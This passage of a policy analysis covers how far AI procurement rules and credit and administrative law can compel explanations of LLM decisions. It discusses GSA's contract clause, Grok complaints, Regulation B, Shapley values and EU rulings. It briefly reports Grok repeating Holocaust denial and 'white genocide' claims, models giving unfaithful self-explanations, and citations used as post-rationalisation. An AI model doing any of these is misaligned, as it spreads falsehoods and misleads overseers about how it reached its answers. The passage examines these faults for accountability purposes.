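The Pentagon took longer, with its procurement policy office issuing guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Compliance is mandatory, but the guidance consists of templates that each part of the military can adapt to the context and risk of a purchase. They include a form for choosing which disclosures to require, instructions to bidders on what to submit, and contract language. Two commands could therefore buy the same model and ask for quite different evidence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts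 for other agencies, had issued its own AI clause about three weeks earlier, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*.

### Vague standards and the complaint about Grok

Critics had warned of uneven application before OMB wrote the memo. In July 2025, Stephenson and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists argued that the Action Plan's phrase "free from top-down ideological bias" had no standard definition when applied to a model. They feared that agencies could misuse such a vague standard or apply it badly, and wanted the government to focus on transparency and explainability instead. OMB did choose transparency as its main tool, but not a kind that would explain why a model produced a specific output.

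Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that OMB set no minimum level of detail for model cards, so vendors can meet the requirement with generic answers. In its card for an earlier Grok model, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about it, and its card for Grok 4.1 didn't include the word "bias". Hickok also criticised the memo's reliance on vendors' own test scores, since companies can tune a model to do well on popular tests. M-25-22 partly addresses this by letting agencies that buy LLMs insist on their own evaluations, but these take work, and a busy contracting office may well accept the vendor's summary.

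Hickok's most serious complaint is about enforcement. Hickok leads policy at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which joined other organisations in telling OMB that Grok violates the executive order. They cited Grok's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points, among other outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that such behaviour would fall under the procurement restrictions and that the consequences for vendors were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

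The public posts are good evidence about the public chatbot, but the version an agency uses may have a different system prompt and different filters. Testing the government version with paired prompts could show whether it has the same faults. The public has no access to that version or to any tests the government has run on it, so outsiders can't tell whether officials investigated the complaint and rejected it or ignored it.

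The timing of xAI's contract also helped the company. It signed an 18-month deal in September 2025, before the memo existed. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. The price was $0.42 per agency, so a threat to withhold payment means little. Any deterrent would have to come from the cost of removing the model and the loss of future business.

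Others think OMB struck a reasonable balance. Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, told Federal News Network in December 2025 that the memo was about accountability in contracts and "not about banning models at all." He thought it gave officials backing to ask vendors harder questions but did not settle how they would audit a model or what would justify ending a contract. Crowell & Moring noted that many developers already publish some of the required information, so the minimum disclosures should require little extra work.

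There is also a good argument for asking about the whole model rather than each output. If a vendor had to give a reason for every answer, it could have the model write one, and an agency couldn't reliably tell whether that reason was true. An agency can rerun a bias test, or read a system prompt and see what changes when the vendor removes a line. But this argument doesn't justify leaving logs off the list, because without the prompt, an agency can't run any of these tests on the answer that someone reported.

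## The federal contract clause that asked vendors to summarise intermediate steps

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that came closer than OMB's memo to requiring an explanation of how a system reached a particular answer. If an AI system reasoned, looked up documents or used tools, it would have to summarise the steps between the agency's input and the system's output. GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so it could affect much of the government.

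GSA wrote three versions of the clause in seven months. It attached the first to a planned update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. In a notice to companies, GSA (2026) promised to consider comments sent by 3 April but not to respond to them formally. It published a revised draft on 17 June, accepted comments until 3 August, and issued the final text in late September, effective 19 October.

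### Why GSA wanted a trail

The duty to summarise intermediate steps appears under the heading "Human Oversight" in paragraph (e)(3) of the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The paragraph required vendors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". GSA didn't argue for the duty at length, but an example shows its use. If the benefits office's model works as an agent that searches the applicant's file, an official who sees only "refuse" has no intermediate step to correct. If she can also see that the agent opened only one of two bank statements, she can open the other and overrule the agent.

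GSA also asked vendors for any information an agency needs to monitor the system and to write the impact assessment that OMB requires in M-25-21.

GSA wrote that "the AI system must summarize" its steps, but the draft is unclear about what produces the summary. Ordinary code could compile it from a log, which would make it a record of the run. The model could instead write a paragraph about what it had just done, but this self-explanation could leave out whatever determined the answer, so a careful buyer would also ask for the log.

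### Actions and decision points

GSA wanted "summarized intermediate processing actions and decision points". The actions are the easy part. When a model searches a file, it writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software carries the request out. That software can log the time, the request and the result without asking the model anything. For the disputed refusal, an invented log might read:

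1. Search the file for "bank statement": two results, dated March and September.
2. Open the statement dated March.
3. Search the file for "appointment": one result.
4. Open the caseworker's note.
5. Write the summary and recommendation.

This log proves that the agent never opened the September statement, which is reason enough to discard the recommendation. It doesn't show why the agent opened one statement and then moved on. That choice is a decision point, and no vendor today can reliably explain what inside the model caused it. The vendor may be able to provide what the model wrote in its working at that moment, but that text isn't a dependable account of the cause.

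A buyer can check the summaries against the raw logs. If 60 randomly chosen summaries omit no important action, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all summaries omit one (by the rule of three, 3 divided by 60). To test whether a step mattered, the office can restart the run after step 2, give the agent the September statement, and count how often the recommendation changes. Anthropic used the same method on its edited transcripts.

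Long runs are harder to summarise because an agent that works for ten hours may take thousands of actions, and a one-page summary has to omit nearly all of them. The person or model writing the summary decides which actions count as decision points, and may leave out the one where the mistake occurred.

### Which model answered

GSA also asked for "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". Many products contain several models and send each request to one of them, often to save money by giving easy requests to a small model. A vendor can often give a true and complete reason for this choice. For example, if a programmer wrote a rule that sends files longer than 20,000 tokens to the larger model, the reason is the length of the file.

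Some routers are trained models themselves. Such a router might score each request for difficulty from 0 to 1 and send anything above 0.5 to the larger model. The vendor can log that the applicant's file scored 0.46 and therefore went to the small model. Explaining why it scored 0.46 and not 0.56 raises the same problem as explaining the larger model's output, though the network is smaller. Vendors can comply if "rationale" means the score and the threshold, but they mostly can't if it means the cause of the score.

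The buyer can check whether the routing made a difference by having the vendor run the disputed file through each model 50 times. If the small model uses the old balance in 30 runs and the larger one in 2, the choice of model explains much of the error.

"Routing" also has a second technical meaning. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network process each token, and the model chooses those parts again at many layers. A 300-token answer from a model with 60 such layers involves 18,000 routing decisions, none of which has a rationale in words. GSA presumably didn't want vendors to summarise these decisions, but a contract should exclude them explicitly.

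### Retrieved, cited or used

Under the third requirement in (e)(3), vendors had to disclose how the system retrieved information and give "complete source attribution", with direct links and relevant excerpts from "materials used in response generation". In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer from that prompt.

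The scope of "used" is unclear. Suppose the search returns ten passages, the answer cites three of them, and only one affected the text. A vendor can list all ten from its log, with links and excerpts, and anyone can read the three citations in the answer, but finding the passage that affected the text takes an experiment.

Whether a cited source supports the answer is a separate matter, which a person can check by opening the link. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

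Those figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but the reported share was more than half. A buyer who samples a few answers could easily miss the bad ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, and answers to medical questions may be harder to source than answers about an agency's own files, so an agency would need to measure its own system.

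A source can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues tested for this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2025) and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation, in which the model already favours an answer from its training and cites a passage that happens to support it.

An agency can test whether a source passage influenced an answer by removing the passage and running the question again. Suppose a claim appears in 48 of 50 runs with the passage and 46 of 50 without it. The passage may support the claim, but it had little effect on whether the model made it. If the count falls from 48 to 3, the claim depends on the passage. If two passages contain the same fact, the tester has to remove both. Someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true can skip the test, because a supporting source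 is enough.

Citation checks can miss errors like the one in the refused applicant's case. The system might cite the old bank statement with a working link and an excerpt that gives the balance as £11,200. The citation would pass because the statement shows exactly that figure, but the figure is from the wrong month. The link would still probably help her more than anything else in paragraph (e)(3), because it would lead her to a document whose date she could dispute.

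### Documents about the system's "logic"

Paragraph (e)(6) of the March draft required vendors to give the government existing commercial documentation on request, under confidentiality protections. This included documentation of "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters".

The vendor of an LLM product can document everything around the model, including the system prompt, temperature, search settings, filters, and the point at which a person has to approve a decision. It can't document the model's own logic in the same way, because nobody wrote that logic.

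GSA asked only for existing documentation, so a vendor with no account of how its model weighs conflicting evidence didn't have to make one up. This was sensible, because an account written to satisfy a contract would probably have been wrong.

A buyer can test the documents by comparing them with what the system does. Suppose the vendor promises in its manual that any file with two conflicting balances goes to a caseworker. The office can submit 100 made-up files with conflicting balances and count how many reach a caseworker. If only 80 do, the manual describes what the developer intended, but one in five of the test files got past the safeguard.

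### Who keeps the log

GSA's definitions were more useful for investigating a disputed answer than most of the explanations it required from vendors. In the March draft, "Government Data" includes prompts, system prompts, source documents, responses, metadata and logs, all of which the government owns. The draft also required vendors to supply tools for keeping detailed records of processing and for exporting conversation histories. An agency needs these records to rerun a disputed request, but OMB had left them off its list of disclosures.

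Agencies could still lose the evidence, because the vendor had to delete all government data at the end of a contract unless the agency directed otherwise. An official who received a complaint a month later might find that the only copy of the prompt was gone.

GSA's privacy requirements also made investigation harder. The June draft required controls to stop vendors' staff from viewing government data during normal operations, including an audit log that tracks processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log could show that the agent opened a document at 10:14, but not what it was looking for or what it found. The agency would have to combine the log with the interaction history, which the June draft also let it export.

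### When the vendor didn't make the model

Many federal contractors are integrators, which build products around another company's model. GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance. The June draft spelled out how the duties would pass down the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that they would reach developers, operators and others who might not be party to the main contract.

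Contractors replied that they could not make this happen. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, made the most detailed objection in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that integrators cannot "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure the proposed clause requires". It also objected on these grounds to the requirement for documents on the model's decision-making and logic, which GSA had kept in the June draft. Only developers have that information, and they don't share it with customers.

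GSA had offered contractors the choice of showing that they had met their own obligations by writing the requirements into their agreements with the developer or by getting a signed statement that the developer had met them. According to the Coalition, neither works in practice, because the major developers sell on standard terms that they won't negotiate and don't sign statements for individual contracts.

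The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but they are right that an integrator can't log a model's full working if the developer shows customers only a summary, as is common.

A contractor can log everything on its own side, including the prompts and documents it sent, which tools ran and what came back. The Coalition accepts that contractors can document their prompts, validate their retrieval systems and sample outputs. That would cover a good part of what GSA asked for in March, but not what happens at the developer's end, such as hidden intermediate steps, routing between the developer's own models, and updates. The Coalition points out that a contractor often won't know a model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes, and an agency that doesn't know which version produced an answer can't replay it.

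The Coalition suggested limiting the duties to information in the contractor's possession or control, and letting contractors submit whatever the developer already publishes. Agencies would then get little about the model that they couldn't download themselves. The Coalition's better idea was that GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved models for contractors to choose from. GSA buys for the whole government, so it has some chance of getting a developer to keep full logs for disputed cases, which a small integrator would have almost no chance of doing.

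An integrator that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers can log all of the model's intermediate steps and even its activations, but it still doesn't know how the original developer trained the model. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (ACT, 2026), written for small and medium-sized software companies, objected that contractors can't audit another company's training decisions, so they couldn't prove that nobody had chosen the training data for partisan reasons, as the June draft required. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

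The revised draft in June also gave developers some protection by exempting trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exemption is reasonable for a training recipe, but a developer might also regard its model's full working or its routing rules as trade secrets, and an investigator would most want to see those.

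### A flat duty to be truthful

GSA relaxed several requirements between March and June but made the one on truthfulness stricter. In March, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system followed OMB's two principles, the first of which is truthfulness, but by June they had to ensure that it followed them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the principles were among the main complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies.

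The Coalition called the standard unachievable because no available LLM can guarantee a true answer every time. Even a model that gets 99.9% of factual questions right has only about a 37% chance of answering 1,000 of them without an error, and less than a 1% chance of answering 5,000, so a vendor serving any busy agency would be in breach within days.

GSA's June draft gave contractors some protection. A contractor owed the cost of removing the model only if it failed to fix a problem after written notice and the agency then ended the contract, so one false answer would not have been enough. But GSA set no minimum time for the repair and didn't define what counted as failing to make one. A contractor told to stop a model from ever stating falsehoods could not comply, no matter how much time it had.

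The Coalition proposed "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, and GSA ended up close to that. The change affects what a vendor has to explain. Under a flat duty, a false answer is a breach whatever its cause. With a duty to make reasonable efforts, the outcome of a dispute depends on what the vendor tested, what it knew about the fault and what it did after the first complaint, all of which it can document.

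### Tests the vendor doesn't see

In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to run automated tests at any time, with its own questions, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on what vendors told it. Vendors had to provide the tools for this. The tests would be run on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", wording that would cover the government's version of Grok, which outside critics couldn't test.

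The government could also keep its test questions and methods secret, though the June draft required it to reveal them if it used them to end a contract for breach of the principles. ACT objected that a company would not learn how the government had judged its model until it was about to lose the contract. It also warned that agencies might interpret the principles differently, and that the standard could change with a new administration or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated. As a reason for concern, it cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which ACT had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

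ACT recognised that the government had a reason for secrecy, since companies that know the questions can build a model to pass them. It therefore asked for a fixed, general description of the tests when the contract is signed. That seems fair, because GSA could describe the tests without revealing any of the requests. For example, it could tell vendors that it will use 200 paired requests on policy subjects, and how large a lean counts as failure.

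These testing rights may help explain a disputed answer more than the summaries of steps would. An agency that can send requests automatically to the live system could run a disputed file hundreds of times with and without a suspect document. A vendor might object to this use because GSA wrote the provision with benchmarks in mind. But the tests may cover any "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to make the objection difficult.

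### The text that took effect in October

GSA made large changes after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main ones. The term "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, as is the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The government may still test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend use "at any time".

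| Subject | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between input and output | System must summarise them | Disclosure still required | Not mentioned in Will's account |
| Documents on the system's logic | Existing documents, on request | Same, except trade secrets | Not mentioned in Will's account |
| Truthful answers | Commercial efforts | Flat duty | Reasonable efforts |
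| Government tests | At any time, with secret methods | Methods revealed only if used to end a contract | Right to test kept |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap left to each contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA may have kept the duties in the first two rows even though Will doesn't mention them, since an article about changes may omit what stayed the same. GSA makes the comparison harder than necessary because it doesn't plan to publish a version with the changes marked. In the July edition of *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that now contains the clause, it encouraged readers to use AI tools to compare its texts. An agency that wants summaries or logs should check that the clause requires them before relying on it, or write the requirement into its own order,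 as the Department of Energy did with logging.

Some provisions that help with explanation survived. According to Will, a vendor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful. If complaints begin in the same week, the agency knows which two versions to compare. According to a client note from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how someone configures and deploys the model. This requirement concerns a system's set-up more than any one answer, but a wrong setting sometimes causes a bad answer.

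The same note describes a change that could make records less complete. GSA's definition of government-owned outputs now excludes "technical system-level generated information" and third parties' proprietary data. If the benefits system had retrieved text from a commercial credit database, for example, the agency might not own that text and could find it harder to keep as evidence. Vendors and agencies may also disagree about whether a routing record is technical information or part of the government's log.

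GSA partly addressed the integrators' concerns. Contractors now have to pass the requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must make "best efforts" to vet them. A developer that hosts its own model receives the agency's prompts, so it would seem to count as one, unlike a developer that only publishes weights. An integrator that builds on a hosted model may therefore still have to ask a much larger company for terms it doesn't offer. But Wiley lists documented due diligence among the ways to demonstrate compliance, which should help an integrator that asked for those terms and didn't get them.

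Some commenters who welcomed the final text still worried about how it would work in practice, as Will reported a week after its release. GSA issued the text as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that it can apply immediately. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion, and it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation through formal rulemaking. GSA has promised a public comment period for that rulemaking but has not set a date.

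## Credit refusals and other decisions for which the law requires reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976, long before LLMs existed, to give applicants a right to the reasons for a refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes notices giving these reasons as a way to make lending decisions more transparent and guard against discrimination.

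Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

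The CFPB sets out what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that may puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile".
- It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.
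- More than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

Lenders therefore have to give only a short list of reasons with almost no detail, but the list must be true. An LLM's explanation of its own output tends to be detailed, but its accuracy is uncertain, so it is a poor source for such a list.

### Ranking the reasons behind a score

A lender can easily produce the list from a traditional scoring model. Suppose the average applicant scores 700 and the cut-off is 650. Compared with that average, one applicant loses 45 points for missed payments, 20 for low income and 15 for a short credit history. Her score is 700 − 45 − 20 − 15 = 620. The lender refuses her and gives those three reasons in that order, and anyone with the points table can check them.

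Even here, the list depends on whom the lender compares her with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with all applicants, as above, or with applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. Suppose people in the second group average 650:

| Factor | Points she loses | Points they lose on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 25 | 20 worse |
| Low income | 20 | 5 | 15 worse |
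| Short history | 15 | 20 | 5 better |

By this comparison, her short history is not a reason for the refusal. Both lists are accurate and lawful. The first explains why she scored below the average applicant, and the second why she scored below people who only just passed.

Some lenders score an applicant first and then review the file. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the review, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the review. A lender that added an LLM as the second stage therefore couldn't use the clear reasons from its scoring model to explain a refusal caused by the LLM.

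### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if it finds the algorithm hard to explain. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't tick the closest item on a sample form if that item isn't the real reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. The notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered 67 documents in all. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary and reduces the compliance burden. This reasoning applied to guidance in general, and the bureau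 did not decide that complexity now excuses a lender from giving reasons.

The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The requirement to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" has no exception for complicated models, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains to lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The CFPB revised Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. However, one of them, the removal of the "effects test", makes individual reasons more important. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

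Enforcement is a bigger worry than the wording of the law. In April 2024 several federal agencies acknowledged in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that some systems are "black boxes" even to their developers, but insisted that existing law still applied. Regulators' attitude has since changed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the guidance ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason.

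Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every credit refusal made with AI, as well as independent audits of lending models. On paper, applicants already have a right to something close to that explanation. The audits would add more, because an applicant given "low income" as the reason can't tell whether the model relied on her income.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). If a refusal results from an incorrect number, seeing that number is likely to help the customer more than a ranked list of factors.

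### Shapley values

In a points table, each factor takes off the same number of points whatever else is in the file. In more complex models the factors interact, so it is less obvious how many points to attribute to each. The usual solution is Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them into a popular tool for explaining models.

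Suppose a second model also gives the applicant 620, but treats her credit history differently. A short history costs nothing by itself but doubles the cost of her missed payments, from 30 points to 60. Low income still costs 20. To find the Shapley values, we add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one costs when it arrives:

- missed payments before short history: missed payments cost 30, then short history costs another 30
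- short history before missed payments: short history costs 0, then missed payments cost 60

On average, missed payments subtract (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points and short history subtracts (30 + 0) / 2 = 15. Low income subtracts 20 in any order. The three values add up to the full 80 points, which is one of the method's main attractions. A lender can rank them as before.

These are the same numbers as in the points table, yet a change in her circumstances would affect her score differently under the two models. With an average-length history, her score would rise from 620 to 635 under the first model, and she would still fail, but it would rise to 650 under the second, and she would pass. Shapley values divide up a shortfall fairly, but working out what would have changed the decision requires a separate calculation.

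The method also has to replace a "missing" factor with something, usually values from other applicants, so the choice of comparison group matters here too. Swapping values can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Three inputs have 8 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates each factor's contribution or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

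### When the input is a whole file

A lender that gives an LLM the applicant's bank statements, payslips and covering letter has no predefined list of inputs. It could treat each token as an input, but a file of 3,000 tokens has about 10^903 combinations. Sampling the combinations makes the calculation manageable, but other problems remain. A token such as "200" is not a reason the lender could give in a letter. Deleting tokens at random leaves garbled text, on which the model may behave oddly. The output also varies by chance, so the lender would have to run each combination many times.

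Treating each document as one input is more practical. Six documents can be included or left out in 64 combinations, so testing each combination 50 times would take 3,200 runs, which a lender could finish overnight. Like the prompt ablations that xAI ran on Grok, this can show which piece of text made the difference. But "your bank statement" is not a specific reason, because a statement shows income, overdraft fees, missed payments, where the applicant shops and whom she sends money to.

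The lender could narrow down the reason for a refusal by editing one fact at a time, such as the salary on the statement. But if the model marked the applicant down for her spelling, the lender won't find out unless it tests that too.

Regulation B is also hard to apply to such a system. When people rather than scores decide, the CFPB requires reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An LLM processes every word of the file, so "reviewed" would cover everything in it, including information that had no effect on the decision.

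### Dun & Bradstreet and the €10 phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy let it withhold the rest.

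An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had supplied nothing more. CK went back to court, and a Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that only supplies a score may owe this information too. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

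An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give CK her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. But the CJEU held that a company can't meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A log of an LLM's multiplications has the same problem, since it is complete but doesn't explain the output.

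The company must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. The CJEU added that this duty applies however complex the operations are. The CFPB had taken a similar position on complex algorithms but withdrew it less than three months after the ruling.

The judges also suggested that, for a profile like CK's, a national court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the points table example, the lender could write that with an average payment record, the applicant would have scored 665 and passed. It could also write that an average income and an average-length history would together have raised her score to 655, though neither alone would have been enough to pass. The applicant can't undo her missed payments,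 so the second statement may be more useful to her.

"What if" statements describe how a model behaves, so a company can make them about an LLM without access to its internals. It could report, for example, that the model recommends approval in 3 of 50 runs with the real balance and in 48 of 50 with a balance of £9,000. But the CJEU was considering a profile made from a limited set of personal data. When a model has read a whole file, hundreds of untested details could also have affected the result, and a court might not accept a few variations as an account of the "principles actually applied".

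The CJEU rejected both full disclosure of trade secrets and a flat refusal to disclose them. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was incompatible with this. CK's experience shows why someone independent needs to check the information, since what the company told her didn't match the profile that led to the refusal. For an LLM, the prompts, logs and test results would help a judge most, and the weights, which are probably the most valuable secret, would help least.

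### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's main law on AI, contains a second right to an explanation. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, rather than the vendor that built the system. The right covers decisions based on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits, and certain systems used in hiring, education, policing and migration. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

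Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It can apply even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right often does not. If the benefits office were in the EU, it could write: "A language model summarised your file and recommended refusal. A caseworker read the summary and refused your claim because it gave your savings as £11,200." That letter would probably satisfy Article 86 without describing the inside of the model, and the applicant would see the mistake at once.

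Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates.

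Two other provisions could make the right hard to use for now. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A bank that installs a system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore try to avoid Article 86 indefinitely, although applicants could still use the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

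### The reasons a US agency must give

Federal agencies in the United States must also justify their decisions, under principles developed by the Supreme Court. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The commission had relied on earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support its order. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, which the justices refused to consider because a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result with better reasons, and won in 1947.

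In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the government's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The government had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give reasons that show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

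If the benefits office were a federal agency, both principles would apply to the official who adopts the model's recommendation. She couldn't just write "The model recommended refusal", because that connects no facts to the decision. She would have to write that the applicant had more than the £10,000 limit on the day of application, and looking for evidence of that should lead her to the September statement. If she refused anyway and the case went to court, the agency's lawyers couldn't defend the decision by citing the missed appointment.

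Neither principle requires her to know what happened inside the model. Courts also avoid asking what the official was thinking, a practice the Supreme Court endorsed in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The agency itself must give a justification that the evidence supports, even if the vendor can explain nothing.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), however, the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the reason was contrived. A court could likewise reject an agency's reason if the agency let a model decide and then had a second model write a legally acceptable reason that no official had considered. Officials with heavy caseloads may be tempted to do this because pasting in the model's paragraph is faster than reviewing the file.

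### Should LLMs stay out of these decisions?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the best-known argument for excluding unexplained models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that if a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, we could use the explanation and discard the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant refused credit can't know whether hers is one of them.

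Her second point is that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque, complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, named inputs. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a short set of rules using only age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate. She also points out that clerical errors in the inputs are hard to notice when a score is secret and complicated, and that a prisoner may already have been denied parole because of such an error.

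This argument is very strong for ordinary credit. The important inputs are named variables, lenders have decades of data, and a points table gives exact reasons without further analysis. A lender would need good evidence that an LLM predicts better before replacing the table with one. The argument is weaker for piles of letters and statements, because a points table cannot process them.

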